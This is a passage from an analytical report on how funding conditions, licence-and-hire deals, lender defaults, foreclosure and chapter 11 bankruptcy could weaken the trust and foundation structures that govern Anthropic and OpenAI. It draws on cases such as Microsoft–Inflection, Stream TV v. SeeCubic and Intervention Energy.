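Two funding rounds had already given OpenAI strong reasons to make that change. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the deal gave OpenAI two years to become a for-profit company and remove the caps. Some reports said that if it failed, investors could take back their money or renegotiate the price, while the New York Times said that the investment would become debt.

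OpenAI's next round gave it less time to restructure and made more money depend on it. In March 2025 OpenAI announced it would raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, mostly from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The first $10 billion was due in April and the other $30 billion by the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion.

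OpenAI was solvent during both rounds but was spending more than it earned. If the 2024 investors had asked for their $6.6 billion back, OpenAI would probably have had to raise the money from new investors, who would have known that it had just failed to restructure and would have wanted better terms.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation about two months before SoftBank's deadline, and SoftBank paid the rest of its money in December. The timing suggests that the condition mattered, but it does not prove that investors forced the change. OpenAI's management also wanted to restructure, and in December 2024 it argued publicly that a company raising so much money needed to offer investors conventional equity. Investors and OpenAI may partly have used the conditions to formalise a plan they already shared, with a penalty to keep OpenAI to it.

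The investors obtained ordinary stock without caps, which was the main thing the reported terms required, but not an end to the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of its plan in May 2025 under pressure from the attorneys general, and SoftBank kept its commitment to invest. SoftBank evidently cared more about what its shares could earn than about who appointed the directors. The deadline may have helped the attorneys general, because OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if it could not satisfy them in time.

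The rounds are good evidence that financing terms can change a lab's structure long before it becomes insolvent. They are weaker evidence that investors can remove a controller, since these investors did not insist on doing so and OpenAI had other sources of money. A rescuer could ask for more from a lab with only three months of cash left.

Anthropic could face a similar condition. Suppose a rescuer offered $20 billion now and another $20 billion if the trust lost its board majority within a year. The board by itself could probably accept the first payment, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, changing the trust would require the votes of the founders and employees. They could refuse, but if the rescuer could also demand its first $20 billion back, the company would have spent much of it by the time they voted.

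## Licensing the models and hiring the staff without buying the company

A rescue investor has to accept the lab's board and control share, at least at first. A larger technology company may want only the lab's researchers and the right to use its models. It can get both through a licence-and-hire deal, which leaves the lab with its charter, its control share and the staff who stay.

### How the deal works

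Suppose a lab has three months of cash left, and a larger company wants its models and 300 of its researchers. The lab grants the company a non-exclusive licence to copy and use the models, so the lab can still use them and license them to others. The founders and researchers resign and sign new contracts with the company, and new managers run what is left of the lab. The lab promises not to sue over the hiring. In return, the company pays a fee, which the lab can use to settle debts and repay investors.

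The board can usually approve the licence and the hiring without a stockholder vote. Stockholders vote on mergers and, under section 271, on sales of substantially all the assets. Here the companies don't merge, the lab still owns its models after granting a non-exclusive licence, and its staff are not assets it can sell.

Stockholders could argue that the licence and the hiring together amount to a sale of the business. This argument would probably be hard to win, because Delaware courts often respect the legal form a company chooses, as they did when they allowed mergers that avoided class votes. It would be stronger against an exclusive licence, which could leave the lab owning models it could not use or license to anyone else.

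### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, was also a PBC. Its founders, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, wrote in *An Inflection point* (2023) that its purpose was to develop AI that would "improve human well-being and productivity", respect individual freedoms and benefit current and future generations. They called the PBC form "a modest step in the right direction".

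By early 2024 Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion, but its chatbot, Pi, was free and had few users. Microsoft was already an investor and had given the company a line of credit. On 19 March 2024, after a letter of intent dated 1 March, Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the parts of the deal.

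| Part of the deal | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Job offers | Almost all of Inflection's team moved to Microsoft, where Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI |
| Non-exclusive licence | Microsoft could use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement |
| Waiver | Inflection and its equity holders gave up any claims over the hiring, in return for a payment |
| Larger line of credit | Inflection could borrow more from Microsoft, with fewer restrictions on how it used the money |
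| Transition services | Some of the staff who had left gave Inflection technical support for a limited period |

Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. It told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy the whole company because it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

The CMA removed the prices Microsoft paid Inflection from its published decision. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024) cites a source who put the total at about $650 million in cash. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* attributes $620 million to the licence and $30 million to the promise not to sue. The split is a poor guide to what Microsoft valued, because the CMA found that AI technology can quickly become obsolete without a team to develop it.

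Inflection used the money to pay investors. Those in its first major funding round, which raised $225 million, were to receive one and a half times their investment, according to a report in The Information quoted by the technology writer Siegler. That comes to about $338 million, which would leave about $312 million for a later round that had raised $1.3 billion. Yet Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in The Information that Inflection had told investors they would recover all their money and more. Siegler suggests that much of the later funding may have come from Microsoft as cloud credits, so Inflection had less cash to repay.

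Anthropic or OpenAI would find it harder to repay investors this way. Delaware law restricts dividends and share buybacks when a company's assets do not comfortably exceed its debts, and both labs have made very large commitments to suppliers. A $20 billion licence fee would cover only about three and a half months of the commitments Anthropic had due in the year after September 2026.

### What became of Inflection's purpose

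Inflection remained a PBC. Its new chief executive, Sean White, insisted in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that "there was no acquisition". He said that the company kept Pi available partly to carry out its public benefit purpose, and that being a PBC let it make choices that might look unprofitable, such as giving Pi away.

Inflection had already begun limiting free use of Pi in August 2024, as it turned towards business customers, according to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024). White expected the limit to affect few users. The company kept developing models but stopped competing to build the largest training systems. Two years later it returned to consumer products with a companion called Pi Journeys, according to Renascence's *Inflection AI relaunches with Pi Journeys after Microsoft exit* (2026).

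If White's account is right, the purpose still had some influence on the company, but it no longer applied to most of the people who had built the models. They now worked for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation whose directors have no duty to promote Inflection's public benefit. No one had to amend or violate Inflection's charter for this to happen.

Other deals have left more of the company behind. When Adept's founders joined Amazon in June 2024, about a third of Adept's employees did not go with them, according to the American Action Forum. In July 2025 Google licensed technology from Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Within days another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company. A trust or foundation overseeing a company in Windsurf's position could have used its approval rights over the sale to Cognition,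 but some of the most valuable staff would already have left.

### How competition authorities have responded

Microsoft told the CMA that it had acquired only a collection of separate assets. It argued that Inflection's employees had each chosen to resign, that the licence was meant to protect them from lawsuits, and that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone.

The CMA rejected this argument. UK merger law defines an enterprise by its business activities, so a team and its know-how can count as one even if the original company survives. Microsoft made the job offers only after the waiver was in place, and the former Inflection team continued its work on consumer AI. The team brought established projects and ways of working that Microsoft could not have obtained by hiring the same number of people separately. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "substantively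 acquired" Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The CMA was assessing competition, so Inflection's mission played no part in the decision. A similar deal with Anthropic or OpenAI would be harder to clear on those grounds, since both are leading competitors.

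In the United States, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of mergers above a certain size, which was $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). They must then normally wait 30 days before completing the deal. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) explains that the duty to notify depends on whether the buyer acquires "assets or stock". Hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence may count as neither. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) points out that the agencies can still investigate and challenge deals that companies did not have to report.

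In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI. In January 2026, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using these deals to get around merger review. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged both agencies to review such deals, citing the Windsurf deal and a much larger one between the chip companies Nvidia and Groq.

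Nvidia announced the Groq deal in December 2025. It paid $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired several executives, including Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross. The Justice Department opened an investigation soon afterwards and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers. Investigators could seek fines if they find wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

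US rules forbid companies from structuring a deal to avoid notifying the antitrust agencies. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an investment bank bought shares on behalf of investors who had not filed. The FTC treated the bank as their agent, and the Justice Department obtained court-approved settlements against them. A licence-and-hire deal may be harder to attack if the buyer has another plausible reason for structuring it that way, such as Microsoft's lack of interest in Pi.

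An investigation after the researchers have moved might lead to a fine but would be unlikely to bring them back. WilmerHale mentions that the FTC could propose new filing rules. If these covered licence-and-hire deals, the waiting period would also give a trust or foundation more time to replace directors or negotiate better terms.

### What a trust or foundation could refuse

The lab's board has to approve the licence and the promise not to sue. At Anthropic, the four trust-elected directors could refuse both, and the trustees could replace any of them who favoured the deal. The two founders on the board might have job offers from the buyer, which would give them a conflict of interest and strengthen the case for leaving the decision to the trust-elected directors. Without a stockholder vote, the founders could not use their 50.1% to block the deal.

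The trustees might learn of such a deal early enough to act. If the notice rule in Anthropic's pre-flotation charter survives, a licence that let a buyer copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could count as a transfer the company must report to them. But if the deal moved as fast as Inflection's, the trustees might have less than three weeks to respond.

OpenAI's foundation could replace any director who supported a deal. But its right to approve sales of the company and its material assets might not cover a non-exclusive licence, because OpenAI would still own its models. The foundation's safety committee might have a stronger claim to a say in the deal, because copying a powerful model onto another company's computers is a security matter.

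A board could also accept the deal but put conditions in the licence. It could require strong security and outside testing before the buyer released a model, and end the licence if the buyer broke those terms. The lab could enforce them because it would stay independent of the buyer, as it would not after a merger, and the trust or foundation would still choose its board.

A lab that had lost most of its engineers and had little money for a lawsuit would struggle to enforce the licence's conditions. The licence would also probably not apply to a new system that the former employees built at the buyer without the licensed technology, even though such systems might be the ones that mattered most.

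### What Microsoft can already use at OpenAI

Microsoft already has a large part of such a deal with OpenAI. Microsoft can use OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, under terms announced in April 2026 in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. The licence is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

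The October 2025 agreement, which the April terms amended, gave Microsoft rights to the models' weights and design and to the code for running and adapting them. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were due to end by 2030. Microsoft therefore already has many of the rights to OpenAI's technology that it had to buy from Inflection for that company's technology in 2024, and it runs its own data centres. For a licence-and-hire deal, it would mainly need OpenAI's staff and a promise from OpenAI not to sue over their departure.

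Microsoft's existing licence weakens OpenAI's bargaining position in a cash shortage. Microsoft would have little reason to pay for rights it already holds until 2032. It could try to hire OpenAI's researchers directly, and they could keep working with many of the same models. The foundation could not prevent this by refusing a licence, and OpenAI and its investors might receive nothing.

Microsoft would have its own reasons to hesitate. OpenAI could sue if former employees used methods outside the licence. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $200 billion at the March 2026 valuation, and taking the staff could destroy much of that value. The licence would also become less useful if OpenAI no longer had the people to build new models. The risks of a lawsuit and of a loss on the stake would matter less if OpenAI could not afford a long court case and its value had already collapsed.

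The April change made it easier for OpenAI to make a deal with a company other than Microsoft. Microsoft's licence was previously exclusive with some exceptions, according to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, so OpenAI would probably have needed Microsoft's agreement to license its models to a competitor. OpenAI may now be able to offer Amazon or Google a similar licence for cash.

Microsoft's rights could also make buying OpenAI outright less attractive. OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion in 2025, before Google made its deal. Press reports attributed the failure of OpenAI's bid partly to a dispute over whether Microsoft would gain access to Windsurf's technology. A rescuer that bought OpenAI and merged the two companies' research might worry that Microsoft would gain access to its technology too, while one that took only a licence and some staff could keep its technology separate.

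### Staff can leave without a deal

The board can refuse to license the models but cannot force employees to stay. California, where both labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar workers from joining a competitor. Former employees still may not take code, weights or trade secrets with them, which is one reason a buyer might pay for a licence and a waiver.

Suppose the buyer in the first example offers $10 billion for a licence and a promise not to sue. The trust-elected directors refuse because they consider the buyer careless about safety. The buyer then offers jobs to the 300 researchers, and 200 accept. The lab keeps its models but receives none of the $10 billion, and the people most able to build the next model now work for the buyer.

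The directors would know before they voted that this could happen. They might accept the $10 billion with weak safety conditions, because refusing would protect the existing models but do little to stop the buyer from developing similar ones.

In 2023, the mere threat of departures weakened OpenAI's board. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so much of the work could have continued there. If the nonprofit's board had kept to its decision, it might have controlled a company with almost no staff.

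Employees could also use this power against a buyer that the trust or foundation had failed to stop. If a lab sold for $200 billion and most of its researchers refused to join the buyer, the buyer would get models that might soon fall behind competitors' models. To avoid this, the buyer would probably negotiate with key researchers before signing, and those researchers could ask for stronger safety commitments as well as higher pay.

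Researchers could more easily hold out for such commitments while other companies were competing to hire them. If the whole industry were short of money, fewer would have another job to go to. They might also disagree about which owner would best serve the mission, and some would put their families' finances first.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also much larger than Inflection, which had about 70 employees. A buyer might hire only a few hundred senior researchers and leave thousands of employees at the lab. The remaining staff could keep the existing products running for a while, but the lab would still owe its lenders and suppliers, and its weaker business would make it harder to pay them.

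## Default: what lenders and compute suppliers can take

A lab that loses its researchers still has to pay for the computing power it ordered for them. If it stops paying, suppliers and lenders can enforce their contractual rights without the trust's or the foundation's consent. What they can take depends on which assets the lab owns and which it has pledged. Other companies own many of the chips Anthropic uses, so if it defaulted, it might lose computing power but keep its models.

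### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion under purchase and lease contracts, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects to owe $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion by September 2027. Most of this is not yet debt. As Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity.

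Once the capacity arrives, Anthropic has few ways to end its three largest cloud contracts. The table combines Sean's figures for those contracts with Zinner's account of when Anthropic can end each one.

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, through July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
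| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, through April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, through May 2033 | If Microsoft does the same; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrived |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The SpaceXAI contracts would be the easiest for Anthropic to cut. They cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so ending them would save about $37 billion a year. But SpaceXAI can also cancel on 90 days' notice, and might do so first if it doubted Anthropic's ability to pay.

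Anthropic's customers have made no matching promises. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company allows for this by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

### Who lends the money and who owns the chips

Anthropic's ordinary bank borrowing is small by comparison. In 2025 it arranged a $2.5 billion revolving credit line, which a company can draw on and repay as it likes, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传Anthropic为IPO扩充资金储备* (2026). Banks were expected to replace it with a line of more than $10 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

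Much larger loans pay for the chips, but Anthropic is not the borrower. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone committed $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), some lenders have a first lien, or first claim on the collateral, and Blackstone has committed to provide second-lien financing, which ranks behind it. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' resale value by an amount equal to the first-lien loans.

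Broadcom had set up a similar $35 billion arrangement with Apollo and Blackstone in June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises Broadcom on $35 Billion Capital Solution with Apollo and Blackstone* (2026). Semafor's *Liz's view* reports that lenders wanted Broadcom's support because Anthropic had no credit rating. About $4.6 billion of notes came without that support. Some investors declined to buy them because they had not seen Anthropic's finances in detail, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic reportedly resists sharing financial info with lenders, Semafor reports citing sources*.

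If Anthropic stopped paying rent on these chips, their owner could ordinarily end the lease, take them back and look for another customer. Anthropic would keep Claude's weights, but it might not have enough chips to run them. Broadcom could lose billions if used chips sold badly, so it would have good reason to give Anthropic more time to pay.

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent. Rijo found that the notes cover only the quarterly fees an Anthropic subsidiary owes on leased equipment, and that Broadcom pays out no cash. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period", and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. After five years without repayment, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and about $1.90 billion at 13%.

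These notes would help Anthropic keep its chips during a cash shortage, but it could not use them to pay staff. They would also turn Broadcom from a lessor into a major creditor. Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic warns in its own filing of potential conflicts of interest created by the loan.

Amazon has a simpler way to collect from Anthropic. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, Amazon had $6.2 billion in interest-free loans to the company. According to Zinner, when the loans mature, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. A supplier that also collects a lab's revenue can therefore recover a debt without seizing the lab's assets.

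### What OpenAI owes

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, so the best figures come from announcements and press reports. It has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft and $138 billion from Amazon, over different periods. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030, down from the $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years that Sam Altman had mentioned a few months earlier.

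OpenAI's own bank credit line was about $4.7 billion in March 2026. Other companies have borrowed much of the money for its data centres, as they have for Anthropic's. The Financial Times estimated in November 2025 that partners including Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave had taken on roughly $100 billion of debt tied to OpenAI. Lenders to those companies have claims on the borrowers and their data centres, so they could not take OpenAI's models just because OpenAI stopped paying rent.

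### How long the cash would last

Anthropic had about $131 billion before its flotation, on Mowshowitz's figures, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale of shares. A rough estimate of how long this $248 billion would last needs several assumptions:

- The clock starts on 1 October 2026 with all $248 billion available, and no investor, bank or supplier provides more.
- Anthropic pays $70.7 billion of its commitments in the first year, then the rest of the $451.6 billion in equal monthly amounts until the end of 2030.
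- It cancels nothing, and every supplier delivers on time.
- Its other costs stay at $23 billion a year. This is what remains of its third-quarter revenue, at an annual rate, after taking away an 11% operating margin and the 55% of revenue that computing cost in the first half.

| Revenue | How long the cash lasts |
| --- | --- |
| Stays at the third-quarter rate, about $67 billion a year | About four years, to autumn 2030 |
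| Falls by half and stays there | Nearly three years, to mid-2029 |
| Stops completely | About two years, to late 2028 |

Distress is therefore a remote prospect for Anthropic. Even if its revenue stopped growing, it would have years to cut costs or raise new money. The largest uncertainty is a plan to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of additional capacity using Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic left this plan out of its table of commitments in October. If the later total also excludes it, paying for it would move the autumn 2030 date nearly a year earlier.

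OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on raising money again, though a cash crisis does not look imminent. Its March 2026 funding round was worth $122 billion, but $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on conditions. The Information reported in February that OpenAI expected to spend about $25 billion more than it took in during 2026, and $57 billion more in 2027. If OpenAI received the other $87 billion in March and those forecasts held, that money would last until early 2028. This estimate excludes any cash OpenAI already had, and the forecasts are old enough that they could be far off by now.

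### Clauses that could bring a default forward

Loan agreements commonly forbid the borrower from selling major assets or pledging them to someone else without the lender's consent. A bank with such a clause could block Anthropic from selling its models, even though Anthropic's trust has no direct vote on such a sale.

Change-of-control clauses could affect the trust and the foundation more directly. Under many of them, a borrower defaults if one buyer acquires a large share of the votes, often between 35% and 50%. Others apply when new directors whom the old board did not approve take most of the seats. The second kind could work against Anthropic's trustees, because replacing all four of their directors to stop a bad deal might let lenders demand repayment.

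SandRidge Energy, an oil and gas company, had a clause like this in its bonds. When an investor tried to replace its board in 2013, the directors warned stockholders that this would let bondholders demand $4.3 billion. The directors could have removed that risk by approving the rival candidates, and the Delaware Court of Chancery criticised them for refusing. It held that they could refuse only if those candidates threatened serious harm to the company or its creditors.

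A change in Anthropic's trust could count as a default, depending on the definitions in its credit agreement and the Broadcom note agreement, both of which Anthropic filed with its prospectus. The same documents would show whether lenders have a claim on Claude's weights, or whether Anthropic could give them one later. The chip loans rely on hardware and Broadcom's support, which suggests that those lenders did not need the models as collateral. OpenAI's loan agreements are not public, so the same questions about its foundation remain open.

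A lender negotiating with a lab in trouble would probably ask for a claim on the weights, which the board could ordinarily grant by itself.

### What directors owe creditors

While a company is solvent, creditors have to protect themselves through their contracts. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007). The start-up Clearwire had agreed to buy the foundation's radio spectrum licences, but ran short of money. The foundation sued three Clearwire directors, arguing that they had served their employer, Goldman Sachs, instead of Clearwire's creditors.

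The court held that creditors cannot bring direct claims against directors for breach of fiduciary duty, even when the company is insolvent. Creditors of an insolvent company can instead bring a derivative suit, which asserts the company's own claim. Any money recovered goes to the company, where it may benefit all creditors.

In *Quadrant Structured Products v. Vertin* (2015), a creditor of Athilon, a financial company, accused Athilon's board of taking large risks to benefit the company's owner. The Court of Chancery said that directors of an insolvent company still owe their duties to the company and do not have to shut it down for its creditors. They can keep trying to save the business if they honestly believe it could recover, even if creditors end up losing more.

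Those rules would give a lab's board some time to look for a rescuer that respected its mission. It is less clear what would happen if protecting the mission cost creditors money. For example, an insolvent lab might owe $100 billion and have two offers for its models, one for $80 billion and one for $65 billion from a buyer that would keep an independent safety committee. Shareholders would get nothing either way, so creditors would bear the full $15 billion loss if the lab took the lower offer.

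The interests that a PBC's directors must weigh could include those of its creditors and the public. But a creditor with no stock could not sue to enforce that balance, whether it wanted the directors to give the mission more weight or less. It could try a derivative suit accusing them of disloyalty, and the directors would reply that the statute protects informed, disinterested decisions. Delaware has no settled rule on how far that protection extends once creditors, rather than shareholders, have the most to lose.

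Creditors could also challenge the sale itself under state fraudulent-transfer laws. These laws apply when an insolvent company gives up property for less than reasonably equivalent value, even if nobody meant to cheat the creditors. The creditors would cite the $80 billion offer as evidence that the price was too low, and the buyer would argue that $65 billion was fair for models with strict safety conditions attached.

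### How a lender forecloses

A lender with a claim on a lab's assets may not need to sue. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in some form, lets a secured creditor collect from most property other than land. Suppose a lab borrows $20 billion against its model weights, source code and patents, the lender files a public notice of its claim, and the lab then misses a payment.

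The lender can take the collateral if it can do so without a breach of the peace, or ask a court to order the lab to hand it over. After notifying the lab, it can sell the collateral at auction or privately. Ten days' notice is generally enough for a business borrower. Every part of the sale must be commercially reasonable, including the advertising, the choice of buyers and the price.

If the assets sell for $15 billion, the lab still owes about $5 billion. If they sell for $30 billion, the lab gets what is left after the debt, expenses and any lower-ranking claims. The lender can instead keep the assets and cancel the debt, but only if the lab agrees after the default and no one else with a claim on the assets objects.

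None of this requires a vote by the lab's stockholders. A buyer at the sale takes the assets free of the foreclosing lender's claim and any claims that rank below it. Like any other buyer of assets, the buyer does not take on the lab's mission unless it agrees to.

Model weights are awkward collateral, though. They are files, usually on a cloud provider's computers, and a lender cannot simply take them. If the lab refused to cooperate, the lender could have to go to court. The weights might also sell for much less without the lab's engineers. These problems would give the lab some bargaining power and might lead a lender to prefer a negotiated transfer to foreclosure.

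### The class vote in Stream TV

Stream TV Networks was developing screens that show 3D images without special glasses. By early 2020 it could not pay its debts and had defaulted on loans from its two secured lenders, who were owed more than $50 million. In May a committee of outside directors agreed to transfer all its assets to SeeCubic, a new company that the lenders controlled. Most of Stream's investors would be able to exchange their shares for shares in SeeCubic.

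Stream's founders, Mathu and Raja Rajan, controlled its Class B stock. The company's charter required a majority of that class to approve any disposal of all or substantially all its assets, but the committee never asked for the vote. The Court of Chancery upheld the deal, reasoning that the board of a failing company could transfer its assets to creditors without stockholder approval.

In June 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Stream TV Networks v. SeeCubic*. It found no exception for insolvency in the charter, and held that section 271 superseded any older rule excusing insolvent companies from a stockholder vote. The assets had to go back to Stream. The holders of a class of stock could therefore block a deal between an insolvent company and its lenders, even if their stock was probably worthless.

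The founders' victory gave them time, but Stream later entered bankruptcy, and a court approved a sale of its assets to SeeCubic in late 2024.

Lenders and their lawyers worried that the ruling would make negotiated transfers too risky. In 2023 Delaware amended section 272 of its corporation law, which already let a board pledge assets without a stockholder vote. The amended section also removes the section 271 vote when a lender forecloses on its collateral. Instead of going through foreclosure, the board can negotiate a transfer or sale of the collateral without that vote if the deal cancels at least as much secured debt as the collateral is worth.

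The amendment also excludes these transactions from any clause adopted since 1 August 2023 that gives stockholders a vote on asset sales, including a class vote, unless the clause expressly covers them. A new company with Stream's charter would probably lose the case that Stream won, provided its assets were worth no more than the debt the deal removed.

### What this would mean for the two labs

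In the example of the $20 billion loan, if the weights were worth $15 billion, the board could give them to the lender under section 272 in return for cancelling the debt. If they were worth $60 billion, the board could not use the exemption, and a transfer of substantially all the lab's assets would need a stockholder vote. The amendment also protects a completed deal from being undone over a mistake about what the assets were worth, if the recipient acted in good faith and gave value, so an objector would need to move quickly.

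| How the lender gets the assets | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lender forecloses without the lab's help | Neither the trust nor the founders have a vote | The foundation has no vote |
| The board transfers collateral worth no more than the debt | The board decides, and the trust elects most of it | The foundation's approval right under its agreement with California probably applies |
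| The board transfers substantially all the assets, and they are worth more than the debt | The founders can also block the deal in the stockholder vote | The foundation's approval and a stockholder vote are both needed |

The second row assumes that Anthropic's charter does not expressly extend a class vote to transfers of collateral. If that is right, section 272 removes the vote in which the founders hold 50.1%, so the trust's directors could settle with a lender over the founders' objections.

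Section 272 limits clauses in a company's charter, but the OpenAI foundation's approval rights also appear in its agreement with California, so the company would probably still need the foundation's consent to hand material assets to a lender. The lender did not sign that agreement, however, and could foreclose if the foundation refused.

A clause that expressly covered transfers to lenders would strengthen either lab's position in a negotiation, but it could not by itself stop a lender from foreclosing. To prevent foreclosure, the trust or foundation would have to stop the board from pledging the assets.

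## Chapter 11 bankruptcy

A lab that expected its lenders to foreclose could file for chapter 11 first. The filing would stop most seizures of its assets. The lab could also reject many contracts it could no longer afford, if neither side had finished performing them, and the other side's claim for damages would usually be treated as unsecured debt. A lab that had promised hundreds of billions of dollars to compute suppliers might file mainly to reject those contracts. But it would need a judge's permission for its most important decisions, and its creditors would gain a say in them.

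### Who can start a case

The board normally decides whether to file for bankruptcy. At Anthropic, the four directors elected by its trust could approve or refuse a filing without the founders' votes. OpenAI's foundation has no listed right to approve a filing, but it can replace the directors who vote on one.

Creditors can also force a company into bankruptcy with an involuntary petition. The U.S. Code's *Title 11* (2019) allows this against businesses but not charities, so creditors could file against OpenAI Group PBC but not its foundation. If a company has 12 or more creditors, at least three must join the petition. Their unsecured claims must total at least $21,050 until March 2028, according to Cullen and Dykman's *Involuntary Petitions in Bankruptcy*.

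Any large supplier would meet the dollar threshold for an involuntary petition, but its claims must also be free of genuine dispute and must not depend on a future event. Anthropic pays for most of its computing power only as it arrives, so a supplier could not count payments for what it had not yet delivered. If the lab contested the petition, the creditors would generally have to show that it was failing to pay its debts on time. If they lost, the judge could make them pay the lab's legal costs, and damages too if they had filed in bad faith.

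A board could therefore stay out of bankruptcy until the lab started missing payments, but waiting that long could hurt the mission. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Start-Up Lawyers Should Know About Bankruptcy* warns mission-driven companies against the "ostrich syndrome" of ignoring financial trouble. A lab that filed with a year of cash left could look for a buyer with good security, but with only a week left it would probably have to take whatever its lenders offered.

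### Vetoes over a filing

A trust or foundation might want a clause requiring its consent before the company files for bankruptcy. Investors and lenders have obtained such clauses, and courts disagree about whether to enforce them.

Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, owed more than $140 million to an investment fund called EIG. JD Supra's *Intervention Energy* recounts that in December 2015 EIG agreed to hold off on collecting in return for one ownership unit and a rule that every owner had to approve a bankruptcy filing. Another owner held 22 million units, but the rule let EIG alone block a filing.

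The company filed in 2016 without EIG's consent, and a Delaware bankruptcy judge, Kevin Carey, allowed the case to continue. Skadden (2017) explains that Carey declined to decide whether state law permitted the clause and relied on federal policy instead. He called the arrangement "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the right to seek bankruptcy relief (quoted in Mondaq's *Golden shares in US bankruptcy cases*).

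Two years later, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit enforced a shareholder's veto over bankruptcy. Franchise Services of North America, a car rental company, had bought Advantage Rent-A-Car with help from the bank Macquarie. A Macquarie subsidiary invested $15 million in return for all of Franchise Services' preferred stock and a charter clause requiring the subsidiary's consent to major decisions, including bankruptcy. Franchise Services also owed Macquarie $3 million. When Franchise Services filed for bankruptcy without that consent, the bankruptcy court dismissed the case, and the appeals court agreed.

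According to the University of Oxford (2018), the court reasoned that state law determines who can file for bankruptcy on a company's behalf, and that a genuine shareholder keeps its vote even if it is also a creditor. The court also found that this shareholder did not control the company, so it had no duty to vote in the company's interest. In *Fifth Circuit Rules That Corporate Charter Provision Requiring Shareholder Consent for Bankruptcy*, Cody and Douglas (2018) note that the court declined to rule on "golden shares", small stakes that lenders obtain mainly to block a filing. According to Mondaq's *In re Franchise Services of North America, Inc*, the judges limited the decision to the facts of the case, in which the investment was much larger than the debt.

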